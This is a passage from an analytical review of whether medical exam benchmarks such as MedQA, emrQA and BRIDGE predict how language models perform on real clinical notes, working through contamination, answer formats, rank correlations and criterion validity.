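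The most serious change is probably the length of the answers. An emrQA answer is usually the whole line around the key phrase, about ten words, while the average answer in the new sets has about four. If a model finds the right place every time but returns the whole ten-word line, as it was trained to, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.4, which gives an F1 score of 0.57. The answer format alone could therefore lower the score by some 40 points, even if the model misunderstands nothing.

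The emrQA score is also an inflated baseline. In *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020) examined 100 emrQA questions and found that 98 of the answers contained the question's key phrase, so a model could find most of them by matching words.

CLIFT's results can be checked against *CliniQG4QA* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which also trained ClinicalBERT on emrQA and tested it on MIMIC-III notes. The model reached an F1 score of 79.6 on 1,287 questions that clinical experts had written or approved, whereas essentially the same model scored between 14 and 37 in CLIFT. The notes come from the same database, so they can't explain a difference of 43 to 65 points. The reference answers in *CliniQG4QA* were longer passages, as in emrQA, which fits the explanation that answer length affects the score. Programs had generated 975 of the questions, and these may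 have resembled the training questions, but the model scored slightly higher (82.8) on the 312 that the experts wrote.

Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun had already tried to separate the effect of new notes from that of new questions in their analysis of emrQA. ClinicalBERT scored 93.1 on emrQA questions about relations between diseases, tests and treatments. On MIMIC-III notes it scored 73.1 with questions from the old templates, 62.0 with paraphrased questions and 48.8 with entirely new ones. So the new notes lowered the score by about 20 points, and the new questions lowered it by up to 24 more. This is the right kind of comparison, but it used only 50 questions, of which just 12 came from the old templates. Together, the two studies suggest that new notes lower the scores of models of this kind by perhaps 15 or 20 points, a substantial loss but far smaller than the ones in CLIFT.

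### What changes with large prompted models

Pal trained the models in CLIFT on a known source dataset. The developer of a large language model usually doesn't disclose its training text, which may include exam questions, journal articles and some clinical notes. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) points out how hard it is to define data that are truly new to such a model. Its solution was to train a small model from scratch on simple stories without typing errors, and then add errors at a controlled rate. A hospital can't control the training data of a commercial model in this way.

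For a prompted model, *D* is therefore the population behind the benchmark, not the training data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), that population includes the texts, prompts, answer formats, scoring rules and judges. A model can also look robust simply because a benchmark resembles its training data.

Contamination can make performance appear to drop when it has not. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions it has never seen, whether they concern exam cases or clinical notes, but has memorised the answers to 30% of a public test set. It scores 0.3 · 100 + 0.7 · 80 = 86% on the benchmark and 80% on the notes. The six-point difference comes from memorisation, not from the hospital text, so it belongs to the adaptivity gap in the formula.

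In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large* tested twelve models for this effect with questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set of practice cases for the US licensing examination. They gave each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded on about 26% of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9%. On average, the models' accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. Even if memory caused all of that advantage, it would raise the overall score of a model that reconstructs 26% of the questions by only about 2 points (0.26 × 7.4).

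The figure could be higher than two points, because a model can benefit from training on a question it cannot reproduce. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models regenerated only 14% to 21% of removed answer options after researchers had fine-tuned them on medical question sets. Failure to reproduce an item is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Reproducing an item doesn't prove memorisation either, since a model can infer the question from four distinctive options.

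An unfamiliar format can instead lower the target score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave models real MIMIC cases, with history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, and asked for the diagnosis. They then trained each model briefly, first on one case with its answer and then on the other cases without answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 86% for MedGemma 4B and from 21.9% to 42.3% for Gemma 3 1B. One labelled case can hardly teach a model much medicine, so unfamiliarity with the task probably caused a good part of the original shortfall. Some of the gain may also have come from practising on the same cases used for the test.

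### Designs that isolate a cause

If two things changed at once, one needs to know the score when each changes alone. Here are invented scores for a move from exam text to notes and from multiple choice to free answers:

| | Multiple choice | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exam text | 90 | 70 |
| Notes | 80 | 50 |

The total loss is 40 points. The notes lower the score by 10 points with multiple choice but by 20 with free answers, so there is no single correct figure for their share. One way to divide the loss is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each change's effect over the possible orders of the changes. It assigns 15 points to the notes and 25 to the format. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses it to divide a change in performance among several distribution shifts. The loss can't be divided if a study reports only the 90 and the 50,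 as CLIFT in effect does.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a loss of performance into three parts. The first comes from a larger share of hard cases that were already common in training, the second from a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes (concept shift), and the third from cases that were rare or absent in training. The method suits a hospital's own prediction model better than a commercial language model, because the user has to know which cases were common in training.

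**Testing the same task on different text**, as Miller and colleagues did, measures the total loss of performance but doesn't identify which feature of the text is responsible. New texts also need new questions, which may happen to be harder. A human baseline helps to detect this, which in medicine means paying clinicians to answer the questions on both kinds of text.

Accuracy can fall when the task changes, even if the cases stay the same. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from 2,576 exam questions without changing the patients or the wording of their cases, and the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The loss of lucky guesses explains little of this. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, *k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.823* gives *k = 0.76*, so accuracy should have fallen only to about 76%. The other 25 points probably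 come from models that use the options as clues, and from questions that have no definite answer without them, such as "Which of the following is true?". (Another language model judged the free answers, but a human expert agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts.) A comparison between multiple-choice exams and free answers about clinical notes could therefore show a loss of 30 points even if the notes themselves made no difference. The experiment didn't include notes, so it can't show how well a model reads them.

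**Parallel items** pair each exam question with a note that has the same medical content. Suppose a model answers both versions correctly in 150 of 200 pairs, only the exam version in 30, only the note version in 8 and neither in 12. It scores 90% on the exam versions and 79% on the notes. Only the 38 pairs with different results help show whether the form matters. If it made no difference, a split as uneven as 30 to 8 would occur by chance about once in 2,000 repetitions of the test. The method's weakness is that the two versions are hard to match. Someone who rewrites an exam question as a note may leave out the pasted paragraphs and missing facts that make real notes difficult, while a real patient who matches an exam question will differ from it in other ways. The model may also have memorised the exam version.

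A controlled edit changes one feature of a text, such as replacing "SOB" with "shortness of breath", and leaves everything else the same. If the model's answers change consistently, the edit is the cause. Removing the image from an image question is also a controlled edit. But an edit doesn't show how much of the total loss a feature explains, because that also depends on how common the feature is. If an abbreviation lowers the score by 10 points on notes that contain it, and 30% of notes contain it, it lowers the overall score by only 3 points. Several features together may also lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

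### Keeping the score and keeping the ranking

Models can keep the same ranking on clinical notes even when their scores fall. For example, three models that score 95, 90 and 85 on a benchmark might score 75, 70 and 65 on notes. The ranking can also change when scores barely move, as when two models go from 91 and 90 to 90 and 91. A hospital choosing between models needs the benchmark ranking to hold on its notes, but it needs the scores to hold as well if it is using them to decide whether the best model is good enough to use.

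In other fields, the ranking of models has often held up better. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews the evidence for ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same, and it largely held on other image datasets too. The paper concludes that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but not about the error rate to expect elsewhere.

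Miller and colleagues found much the same for text. A straight line relating models' SQuAD scores to their scores on Amazon reviews explained 89% of the variation in the latter. Each additional point on SQuAD corresponded to about 1.36 more points on Amazon reviews, so the better models lost less. Some of the top models were exceptions, with XLNet falling from first place on SQuAD to fifth on Amazon reviews.

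In CLIFT, the models' order on emrQA mostly did not hold on the other test sets. PubMedBERT was the best model on emrQA and the worst on the heart disease questions. With twelve models, rank correlations between about −0.58 and 0.58 could be due to chance, so only the smoking set shows a clear relationship with emrQA. One reason the order changed is that all twelve models scored within about six points of each other on emrQA, and such small differences are a poor guide to the order on other datasets. The SQuAD models were much further apart.

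Contamination can raise scores without changing how the models rank. In the *Peer Review File* of *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026), a reviewer objected that the models might have seen the public benchmarks in training. Krithik Vishwanath and his co-authors then added 100 private queries that clinicians had sent to a hospital's own GPT system. Physicians who didn't know which system had written each answer rated the general models between 3.52 and 3.62 out of 4, and the two clinical tools 3.17 and 3.24. The general models had also led on the public benchmarks, so contamination is unlikely to be the reason for their lead. But we can't tell from the new ratings whether the public scores were too high, because one can't subtract a rating out of 4 from a percentage.

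Differences in format can also change how models rank. Wang and Heckel ranked a group of models on two mathematics benchmarks, one with free answers and one with multiple choice. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.58 at first and 0.91 after brief training on each task. If the same happens in medicine, a model that ranks several places lower on clinical notes than on an exam may only be less familiar with the format of the notes.

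## Do exam and literature scores predict clinical performance?

*Criterion validity* is how well a test score predicts the real-world performance it is meant to represent. A medical benchmark has it if models that score higher also do better with patients' cases. The term comes from psychology, and *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should check medical benchmarks the way psychologists check their tests. Its example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire that has criterion validity if its scores agree with psychiatrists' diagnoses or predict later episodes of depression.

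*Content validity* is how well the items cover the subject. A review of the Beck inventory in 1982 found that it covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well and two partly, and left out agitation. A questionnaire with such gaps may still predict diagnoses. *Construct validity* is how far differences in scores come from differences in the thing the test is meant to measure, such as depression or medical knowledge, which nobody can observe directly. The scores should agree with other measures of the same thing but not with measures of unrelated things. Many specialists now treat criterion and content validity as two kinds of evidence for construct validity.

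Alaa and colleagues point out that researchers have long compared doctors' licensing scores with their later professional performance. That evidence doesn't apply to language models. A person who can answer exam questions about heart failure has usually also spent years on wards and can read a progress note. A model may have learned to answer the questions without learning to read the notes.

### Correlations across 168 studies

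Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, searched the literature from January 2023 to January 2025 for studies that tested at least three language models on a clinical task. They found 168 studies, with 195 tasks and 702 scores for 85 models. For each task, they computed the rank correlation between the models' clinical scores and their published scores on each of fifteen benchmarks, including several parts of MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exams. They then averaged each benchmark's correlations over the tasks, giving more weight to larger samples.

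| Benchmark | Subject | Average rank correlation with clinical scores |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 0.588 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.540 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance questions | 0.539 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.524 |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 0.390 |
| MMLU Anatomy | Anatomy questions | 0.297 |

MedQA ranked first of the fifteen and PubMedQA fourteenth. Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau (*τ*), which is easier to interpret. It is the share of model pairs that come in the same order on both tests minus the share that come in the opposite order. If there are no ties, the share in the same order is (1 + *τ*)/2. MedQA's tau of 0.520 therefore means it ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order as their clinical performance. PubMedQA's 0.322 corresponds to 66%, and random ordering would average 50%.

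School mathematics scores predicted clinical scores as well as Indian medical exam scores did, and programming scores did nearly as well. Larger and newer models tend to be better at everything, so MedQA probably predicts clinical scores largely because it measures general ability. Its average correlation with the general benchmarks was 0.867, which is evidence against its construct validity as a test of medical knowledge but doesn't prevent its use for prediction.

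PubMedQA is the only one of the fifteen benchmarks built from research papers, so the evidence that literature scores predict clinical performance poorly comes from one dataset. Kim and Yoon suggest that PubMedQA is closer to summarising research than to clinical reasoning. Its small test set and disputable labels may also contribute to the poor prediction.

MedQA's correlation also depended heavily on the type of clinical task. The last column below is calculated from Kendall's tau.

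| Type of task | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

Information extraction, which had the lowest average correlation, is a large part of what a hospital might want a model to do with its notes. But these averages are rough because the typical task included only three or four models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so averaging five or even thirteen such values doesn't give a precise figure.

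### What counted as clinical performance

Kim and Yoon describe their outcome as performance in real-world clinical settings, but 39% of the 702 scores came from board examinations and quizzes, and another 39% from clinical vignettes. The vignettes could come from real patient data, published case reports or patients invented by a language model. Two thirds of all the scores came from multiple-choice questions.

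Part of the correlation is therefore between one exam and another. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 for tasks based on board examinations and 0.66 for quizzes, but 0.58 for patients' common questions, 0.54 for vignettes and 0.36 for everything else. Without the examinations and quizzes, the average falls from 0.59 to about 0.50 if the remaining groups are weighted by their number of tasks. Even this lower figure mostly reflects performance on edited text, because few of the tasks can have used unedited clinical notes.

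The other weakness is that 42.4% of the medical benchmark scores were missing. Kim and Yoon collected scores from papers and model documentation, and estimated the missing ones from each model's scores on other benchmarks. When they hid some known scores and estimated them in the same way, the average error was only about two points. MedQA had scores for 129 of the 138 models and PubMedQA for 99, but each MMLU medical subject had only 60 to 64. The result for MedQA therefore hardly depends on the estimates, but its narrow lead over the MMLU subjects does.

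The models in these studies ranged from small open models with seven billion parameters to GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such a wide range of ability raises the correlation, so it would be far lower than 0.59 among the leading models of late 2026, whose MedQA scores are nearly equal.

### Ten patient notes for each exam question

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA against real hospital records from a large academic medical centre. They classified the right answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis, such as pulmonary embolism. They then searched for ten progress notes that listed that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", where the doctor records conclusions and next steps. The models had to reach the doctor's decision without a list of options.

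Their main measure was

*α = P(correct on the case | correct on the item)*,

the probability that a model gets a case right, given that it answered the matching exam question correctly. With perfect criterion validity, they write, *α* would approach 1. It turned out to be between 0.29 and 0.56, mostly not far above the model's overall accuracy on the cases. They conclude that a right answer on MedQA does not strongly predict a right decision about a similar patient.

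Neither of these comparisons is quite the right one. A model that got every case right would have an *α* of 1 even if the exam items carried no information. And a model's overall accuracy on the cases already includes the cases whose items it answered correctly, so *α* can't be far above it when most items are correct. The informative comparison is between *α* and

*β = P(correct on the case | wrong on the item)*.

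Alaa and colleagues do not report *β*, but it follows from their figures. If *a* is a model's accuracy on MedQA and *r* its accuracy on the cases, then

*r = aα + (1 − a)β*, so *β = (r − aα) / (1 − a)*.

For PMY MedLlama, one of several medical versions of Llama in the study, this gives (0.36 − 0.75 · 0.45) / 0.25 = 0.09.

| Model | MedQA (*a*) | Patient cases (*r*) | Case right if item right (*α*) | Case right if item wrong (*β*, calculated) |
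|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

GPT-4 was almost equally likely to get a case right whether or not it had answered the matching exam item correctly. The published figures are rounded, so the true difference could be zero. For four other models, the exam items were quite informative about the cases. PMY MedLlama was five times as likely to get a case right when it had answered the matching item correctly as when it had not. For JSL MedLlama, Biomerge and Orpomed, the ratio was between 2.6 and 3.6.

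The calculation assumes that all three published figures cover the same items with equal weight. This would be wrong if, for example, some rare diagnoses had fewer than ten notes. Because of rounding, PMY MedLlama's *β* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.13. The association may also have a cause other than shared medical knowledge. If a model is better at naming diagnoses than drugs in both settings, that alone would raise *α* above *β*.

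### Informative items, but a different ranking

Although the items were informative for most models, the models' ranking on MedQA hardly carried over to the cases. The rank correlation between the two accuracy columns is about −0.04. Llama 3 was sixth of seven on MedQA and first on the cases, while PMY MedLlama fell from first to a tie for fourth. (GPT-4 came second on MedQA in Alaa and colleagues' table, although they write that it led.) With only seven models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate true correlation is still possible.

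These two results are compatible. *α* and *β* compare one model's performance on subjects it knows well and subjects it knows badly. Differences between models also depend on other abilities, such as finding the relevant facts in a long note or answering without a list of options. Llama 3 got 39% of the cases right even where it had missed the exam item. PMY MedLlama got only 45% right where it had answered the item correctly, so its greater exam knowledge gave it little advantage on the notes.

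GPT-4's low rank may be partly an artefact, because it often gave no answer on the notes. If these non-responses counted as errors and made up 42% of the notes, GPT-4's accuracy on the rest would have been 48%, the same as Llama 3's. Non-responses counted this way would also shrink the difference between its *α* and *β*. In Kim and Yoon's estimates, which pool many tasks, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ranked highest. Even so, leaving GPT-4 out of Alaa and colleagues' comparison raises the rank correlation only to 0.12.

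The average accuracy of the seven models fell from 61% on MedQA to 36% on the cases, but this drop does not measure how difficult the notes were. Removing the answer options from exam questions was enough to lower the accuracy of Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models by 31 points. The exam questions are also only loosely matched to the notes. A doctor's plan may include a drug only because the patient has taken it for years, in which case the note may contain nothing that calls for the knowledge the exam question tested. Alaa and colleagues themselves suggest that the right answer may not be the best basis for finding similar patients.

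Alaa and colleagues also examined content validity, using a program called cTAKES to search the MedQA questions and the hospital notes for terms in the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue that combines several medical vocabularies. The notes contained far more medical concepts than the exam vignettes, many of them irrelevant to the decision. They then sorted the questions and notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation and found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. This imbalance doesn't necessarily make MedQA a poor predictor of performance on treatment tasks. In Kim and Yoon's data, MedQA scores correlated most strongly with performance on those tasks, though there were only five of them.

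### Evidence from newer benchmarks

More recent models show the same gap between knowing medical facts and applying them to a case. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes 1,536 physician-written items in Chinese, covering guideline knowledge, standardised scenarios and real-world laboratory scenarios. Ten models scored 0.975–0.997 on guideline knowledge, but 0.292–0.658 on the standardised scenarios and 0.182–0.447 on the real-world ones. The models' ranking changed across the three types of item, which is unsurprising because their knowledge scores span only 0.022.

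In the real-world scenarios, the models averaged 0.770 for identifying the clinical information, but only 0.165 for matching it to evidence and 0.160 for recommendations. Some of this gap is probably due to the scoring. Each criterion that states a medical claim is tied to a specific passage in a source, so a sensible recommendation based on other grounds could receive little credit.

High MedQA and MedMCQA scores also did not reliably predict performance on two practical tasks in *MEDIC* (2024), clinical calculations and querying a database of patient records. In *FDARxBench* (2026), which tests reasoning across passages in US drug documents, the correlation with MedQA was −0.41 over ten models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.83 to 0.30, so the data are also consistent with no correlation or a weak positive one.

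### General models against specialised tools

The best recent evidence in favour of exam scores comes from the study that Vishwanath and his co-authors published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They compared three general models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They used 500 MedQA questions, 500 items from HealthBench (OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians), and the 100 private queries from clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. The MedQA and HealthBench scores below are from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

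| System | MedQA, % | HealthBench, of 100 | Clinicians' queries, rated 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The three general models beat the two clinical tools on both MedQA and the real queries, a match that would happen by chance one time in ten. All five systems also ranked in the same order on both, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. That second figure overstates the evidence, because the ratings did not differ significantly among the three general models or between the two clinical tools.

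Differences in MedQA scores did not match differences in ratings. Gemini answered 36 more MedQA questions correctly than Claude, but its rating was only 0.10 higher. Claude answered three more than OpenEvidence, and its rating was 0.28 higher. Judging by MedQA scores alone, one would have grouped Claude with the clinical tools, but its rating was closer to Gemini's.

Reviewers objected that OpenAI made both HealthBench and one of the competing models, and that a GPT model was the only judge in the first version. The researchers replaced that judge with a panel of three models from different companies, but these were the three general models in the comparison. They eventually agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. A reviewer also objected that they had queried the clinical tools through a web browser and the general models through a programming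 interface. This was hard to avoid because the clinical tools had no public programming interface.

Three of twelve physicians scored each response, and they agreed little on individual items (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, most disagreements were between neighbouring marks, and all twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall.

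Refusals may matter more, since UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries and the general models refused 1% to 3%. If every refusal received the lowest mark, 1, UpToDate's actual answers averaged (3.17 − 0.19) / 0.81 = 3.68, about as good as Gemini's. If refusals averaged 2, its answers averaged 3.44. A hospital may reasonably count a refusal as a failure, but it is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer, and MedQA has no equivalent.

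OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84, and Vishwanath and his co-authors infer that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The physicians' comments on OpenEvidence's low-scoring answers only partly support this. They complained of disorganised answers 13 times, but also of incomplete clinical content 15 times and missing safety-critical information 12 times. The comments were optional, so the counts are only a rough guide.

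### Studies with the opposite result

Both companies rejected the findings, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. UpToDate criticised the small sample, which others cannot reproduce because most of the queries are private. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, stood by the study and its disclosures. Spichak also reports that a later preprint found OpenEvidence better than the general models, but that OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

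That preprint is apparently *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng et al., 2026). It used 620 queries that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence, and 149 physicians compared the answers without knowing their source. In each study, the queries came from users of one kind of product, and that kind of product won. People may learn which questions a tool handles well and bring it more of those. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. If others do the same, neither set of queries represents clinical questions as a whole.

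The four specialised clinical tools tested in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) also outperformed the four best general models. The benchmark consists of 100 real written consultations in which a doctor asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A system's score counts both the inappropriate actions it recommends and the appropriate ones it omits, with more weight for severe consequences. Prompts that asked for completeness helped the general models and hurt the clinical tools, but the clinical tools did better under every prompt.

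A reviewer of the *Nature Medicine* study had noticed the conflict with an earlier version of NOHARM, in which the specialised system led very narrowly. The studies used different model versions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But they show that a hospital can't rely on a lead of several points on MedQA to predict which kind of product will give better advice. More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and a model answering a multiple-choice question has no opportunity to leave out a necessary test.

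### Checking how a benchmark was made

Most published benchmarks have never been compared with clinical performance, but users can at least examine how the developers built them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design, data, scoring, validation and maintenance. Criterion 35 is whether scores correlate with real clinical performance. Other criteria relevant to transfer include whether the data represent the target population (16), whether the developers dealt with contamination (23), whether the tasks realistically simulate clinical settings (33) and whether the benchmark can distinguish between models of different levels (34).

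Chen and colleagues applied the checklist to 56 medical benchmarks. A language model gave the first scores, which three researchers then corrected. Forty-nine benchmarks did not address contamination, 50 did not test whether small changes to the input alter the results, and 51 did not test how models express uncertainty. Only 21 used highly realistic clinical scenarios.

These counts cover what developers did and documented, not how much each omission matters for prediction. A benchmark could satisfy most of the 46 criteria, including those for licences, installation and user feedback, and still rank models in the wrong order for a given hospital. The checklist is therefore more useful for finding specific weaknesses than for producing a total score.

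### Exams as a screening test

The evidence supports a modest use for exam scores, to exclude weak models before a more expensive test. An exam with a fixed answer key costs little to run, needs no doctors to mark it and gives scores that can be compared between models. Medical licensing similarly establishes that a candidate has the minimum knowledge to begin practice, and is not expected to identify the best doctor on a ward. *MEDIC* also treats automatic scores as a way to narrow the choice of models before people evaluate them in practice.

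For this purpose, MedQA only has to give low scores to the models that would do badly, not rank all models perfectly. A model's mistakes on it are informative. In Alaa and colleagues' data, every model did worse on cases whose exam item it had missed than on cases whose item it had answered correctly.

Whether screening models by MedQA score would have helped a hospital depends on the cut-off. Excluding only models below 50% would have saved some work by dropping Orpomed, which was also the worst on the patient cases. Keeping only the top three would have excluded Llama 3 and Chimera Llama, the two best on the cases.

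This kind of screening is still useful for small open models. The leading commercial models of late 2026 would all pass, so the hospital would need other evidence to choose between them and to decide whether any is ready for use.

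## How language models score on clinical notes

Scoring models on clinical text is a more direct test than an exam. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 87 such tasks in nine languages, with 138,472 test items. Of the tasks, 35 are in English, 16 in Chinese and 14 in Spanish. The April 2025 preprint compared 52 models. By October 2025 the comparison covered 95, as does the version that *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in 2026.

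### What the score of 44 means

DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, scored 92 on questions from the US medical licensing examination but only 44.2 on BRIDGE. No other model in the preprint by Wu and colleagues scored higher on BRIDGE without worked examples.

In 2026 the hospital group behind the study repeated the comparison in a press release, Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, giving an exam score of 92 and a benchmark score of 44.8%. The release attributes both scores to the highest-performing model, but they may come from two different models. In the preprint, 92 was DeepSeek-R1's exam score. The project's public leaderboard, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), lists DeepSeek-R1 at 44.25 and Gemini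 2.5 Flash at 44.84. The trade magazine Medical Economics made a stronger claim in *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), writing that the best model "handled fewer than half of the benchmark's clinical tasks".

The overall score is the plain average of 87 scores, not a count of tasks, and different types of task use different measures. DeepSeek-R1's scores on the leaderboard range from 1.7 to 98.0, with twelve above 80 and six below 10. The preprint's best zero-shot scores for each type of task show where the average comes from.

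| Type of task | What the model must return | Best zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Whether one text follows from another | 87.6 |
| Classification | A label, such as a diagnosis or a risk group | 69.5 |
| Semantic similarity | How alike two texts are | 48.1 |
| Entity extraction | Every disease, drug or test, with its type | 46.2 |
| Summarisation | A short free text | 34.7 |
| Event extraction | Entities with details such as time or severity | 30.6 |
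| Question answering | A free-text answer | 18.4 |
| Coding | Codes from a standard catalogue of diseases or procedures | 9.9 |

The first two types resemble an exam, since the model picks from a short list of answers. In one classification task, MIMIC-IV CDM, the model must identify which of a few abdominal diseases a real hospital patient has. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.6 on it, about the same as on the licensing questions. The task is easier than most diagnosis on a ward because there are so few answers to choose from, but the result shows that hospital text alone doesn't halve a model's score.

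The scores in the lower half of the table are low partly because of how they are calculated. A program compares each summary or answer with one reference text, so a correct answer in different words can lose most of the marks. Two doctors who summarised the same admission would probably score well below 100 against each other, but nobody has measured this for BRIDGE, which has no human baseline. Wu and colleagues list the missing baseline as a limitation, along with mixing measures and not rechecking the original datasets' labels. They argue that wrong labels matter little for comparing models, which is reasonable, but wrong labels do affect how far models score below 100.

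BRIDGE also counts an answer in the wrong format as invalid, even if the content is right. It covers more than clinical notes, since 19 of its 87 tasks come from online consultations. The other 68 come from hospital records or published case reports, which the preprint's totals don't separate. The scores of 92 and 44 therefore differ in the task, the scoring and often the language, as well as the type of text.

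Scores on single tasks can mislead as well. In predicting whether a patient in MIMIC-III will die in hospital, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.8, while Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that ranks 103rd of 107 on the leaderboard, scored 89.9. This is probably because most patients survive, so a model that nearly always predicts survival gets a high score without understanding the notes.

### Five worked examples

Adding five worked examples to the prompt improved 51 of the 52 models in the preprint. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the highest overall score, 55.5, up from 43.8 without examples.

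| Task | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names, dates and other identifying details, Spanish (MEDDOCAN) | 34.1 | 95.3 |
| The same, English (n2c2 2006) | 29.8 | 83.0 |
| Extracting medication details | 7.6 | 44.4 |
| Finding problems, tests and treatments (n2c2 2010) | 40.0 | 64.0 |
| Inference (MedNLI) | 80.7 | 86.5 |
| Abdominal diagnosis (MIMIC-IV CDM) | 90.0 | 86.3 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro could certainly recognise names and dates before it was given five Spanish documents. It could learn the dataset's conventions from them, such as which categories to use, where a marked phrase begins and ends, and how to write the answer. Most of the zero-shot loss on these tasks was therefore due to the unfamiliar task rather than poor reading of the text. A hospital that writes its own instructions and shows the model a few of its labelled notes could expect some of the same gain.

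Coding improved much less, to about 15. Five examples can't cover the thousands of codes in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and Wu and colleagues note that many models have no built-in mapping from diagnosis to code. A program that looks up the codes might help more than a better prompt.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering slightly improved the scores of only two of the 52. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 44.2 to 42.1. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models lack the medical knowledge to support several steps of reasoning. This fits poorly with their finding that models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, did well. Those models already reason without being asked, and a long explanation may have made it harder for the others to keep to the required format.

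The leaderboard's last recorded update was on 8 April 2026, when it had 107 models, so it can't yet show how the leading commercial models of late 2026 would do. Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on a hospital's own machines, led the zero-shot ranking with 46.7, which was 2.5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Nearly a quarter of that lead comes from the mortality task, where Gemma scored 87.1. When models were given five examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro still led, ahead of Gemma 4 31B, which scored 54.9.

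### The same kind of task on journal text

BRIDGE can't show how much of the difficulty comes from extraction and how much comes from the notes. Journal abstracts can serve as a control because they are edited and contain no ward shorthand. If prompted models also do badly at extracting information from abstracts compared with small models trained for that task, the notes can't fully explain the poor results.

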